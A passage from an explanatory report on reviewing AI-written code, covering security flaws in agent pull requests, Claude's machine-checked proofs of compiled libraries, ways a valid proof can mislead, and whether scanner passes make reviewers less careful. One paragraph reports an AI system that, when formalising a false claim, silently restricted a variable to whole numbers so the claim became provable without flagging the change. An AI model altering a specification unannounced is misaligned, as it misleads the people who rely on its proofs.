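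*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* examined 675 security-related changes from AI agents and found a small set of recurring weaknesses, including injection flaws and file paths that lead outside the permitted folder. Reviewers could put these on a checklist and look for them first.

*Waypoint* (2026) cites a study in which verification took 22.4% of the working session. If agents keep producing more changes and the number of reviewers stays the same, each change will get less attention.

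### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every input, not just the ones a test checks. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement, for example that the program exits normally, without a memory error, on any input under 64 MB. Claude wrote the proof, and a small, trusted program called the Rocq kernel checked every step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs and took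 a few weeks. The title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives their scale.

Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

The proofs assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, a much more common type of processor.

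A proof covers only the property someone chose to prove. For example, a program with an empty certificate check could still be proved never to crash, because the empty check doesn't crash. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by employees of a verification company, describes two other ways a valid proof can mislead. The mathematical model may not match the program, a risk that Anthropic reduced by working on compiled code, or the proved statement may not express what people wanted.

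In one example of the second problem, researchers gave an AI system a deliberately false claim: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (it should be 45). The system translated the claim into formal mathematics but restricted *x* to whole numbers without flagging the change. No whole number makes 3ˣ equal 5, so the condition can never hold, and the false claim becomes provable.

People miss such errors too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark for AI-written proofs about programs and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. The benchmark's authors had accepted all of them. Tolmach and Klaus therefore want people to review the model and the specification even when a machine has checked the proof. For most application code, somebody would first have to write down what "secure" means for that program.

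### When a check makes people less careful

Any visible check might lead people to trust code more than the check justifies. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by giving developers the same insecure code with and without a "scan passed" label. The closest evidence comes from the modified Stack Overflow, where wrong labels misled four people. In the TiCoder experiment, participants with tests were slightly more confident, but the difference was not significant, and they were also right much more often.

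A pass from one scanner is also weak evidence. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw. Of these, 24,148 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 446 were flagged by all three. An add-on that displayed a pass from one scanner could easily have a warning from another.

How much any extra trust matters depends on how many flaws the scanner catches. Suppose 40 of 100 suggestions are flawed and a reviewer accepts 70% of the flawed code she sees. Without a scanner, she accepts 28 flawed suggestions. If a scanner catches half of the flaws and the team fixes those, she sees 20 and accepts 14. If she relaxes because the code has passed a scan and accepts 90% instead, she accepts 18, which is four more than if she had stayed as careful but still ten fewer than without the scanner.

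$$\text{Flaws shipped} = \text{flawed suggestions} \times (1 - \text{share caught}) \times \text{share accepted}$$

| Scanner | Flaws that reach the reviewer | Shipped if she accepts 70% | Shipped if she accepts 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 28 | 36 |
| Catches 50% | 20 | 14 | 18 |
| Catches 26%, like CodeQL above | 30 | 21 | 27 |
| Catches 5.6%, as on the hardest tasks for scanners | 38 | 26 | 34 |

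A scanner that catches half of the flaws can't leave this team worse off, because even a reviewer who accepted everything would let only 20 through, compared with 28 for a careful reviewer working alone. At CodeQL's catch rate, a relaxed reviewer would let 27 through, which is almost no improvement. The calculation also assumes that scanners and people miss different flaws. If the flaws the scanner misses are also the hardest for a person to see, the reviewer may accept more of them even if she stays just as careful.

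At the lowest catch rate, the scanner does harm if it makes her relax. The team then ships 34 flaws, all of which have passed a scan, instead of 28.
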